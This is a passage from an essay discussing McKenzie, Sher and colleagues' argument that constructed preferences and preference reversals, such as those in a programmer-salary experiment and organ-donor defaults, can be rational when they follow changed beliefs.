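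In *Constructed Preferences, Rationality, and Choice Architecture*, McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2018) accept that people often construct their preferences while answering, but deny that this is irrational. They argue that people don't need a ready-made opinion of every possible option, as long as they construct their preferences sensibly from what they know, including what they can learn from the question itself.

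One of their examples concerns two applicants for a programming job that uses an invented language. One has a grade average of 3.8 and has written 10 programs in the language, and the other has an average of 3.1 and has written 70. People who see only the first applicant offer a higher salary than people who see only the second, but people who see both offer more to the second. People who see both also have more information, which may explain the apparent preference reversal. Someone who sees only the first applicant can't know whether 10 programs is a lot, and the second applicant's 70 suggests that it isn't.

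To test this explanation, Sher and McKenzie asked people who had seen one or both applicants how much experience applicants in general were likely to have. They then gave these estimates to other people, each of whom judged a single applicant. The reversal appeared again, although none of these people had compared the two applicants. So a change in beliefs was enough to produce the reversal, and the participants may have wanted the same things in a programmer throughout.

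For McKenzie and colleagues, a change in preference is rational if it matches what the person has reasonably come to believe. They similarly explain that more people become organ donors when that is the default because people take the default as a recommendation. A rater may likewise take a trainer's choice of examples as a sign of what experienced people have found to matter. On this view, training leaves a person's values untouched if they would still form the same preferences from the same beliefs. The training doesn't have to preserve a stored ranking, because the person may never have had one.

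This standard is easier to test than the others, since researchers can measure beliefs separately and check whether they account for the new answers. It also shows which cases the defense doesn't cover. McKenzie and colleagues don't claim that people always construct preferences rationally, and a social security number contains no information about a keyboard. The gambles are also hard to defend this way, because people could see the chances and prizes both when choosing and when pricing. Unless the request for a price told them something new about the bets, a change in beliefs cannot explain why their rankings reversed.
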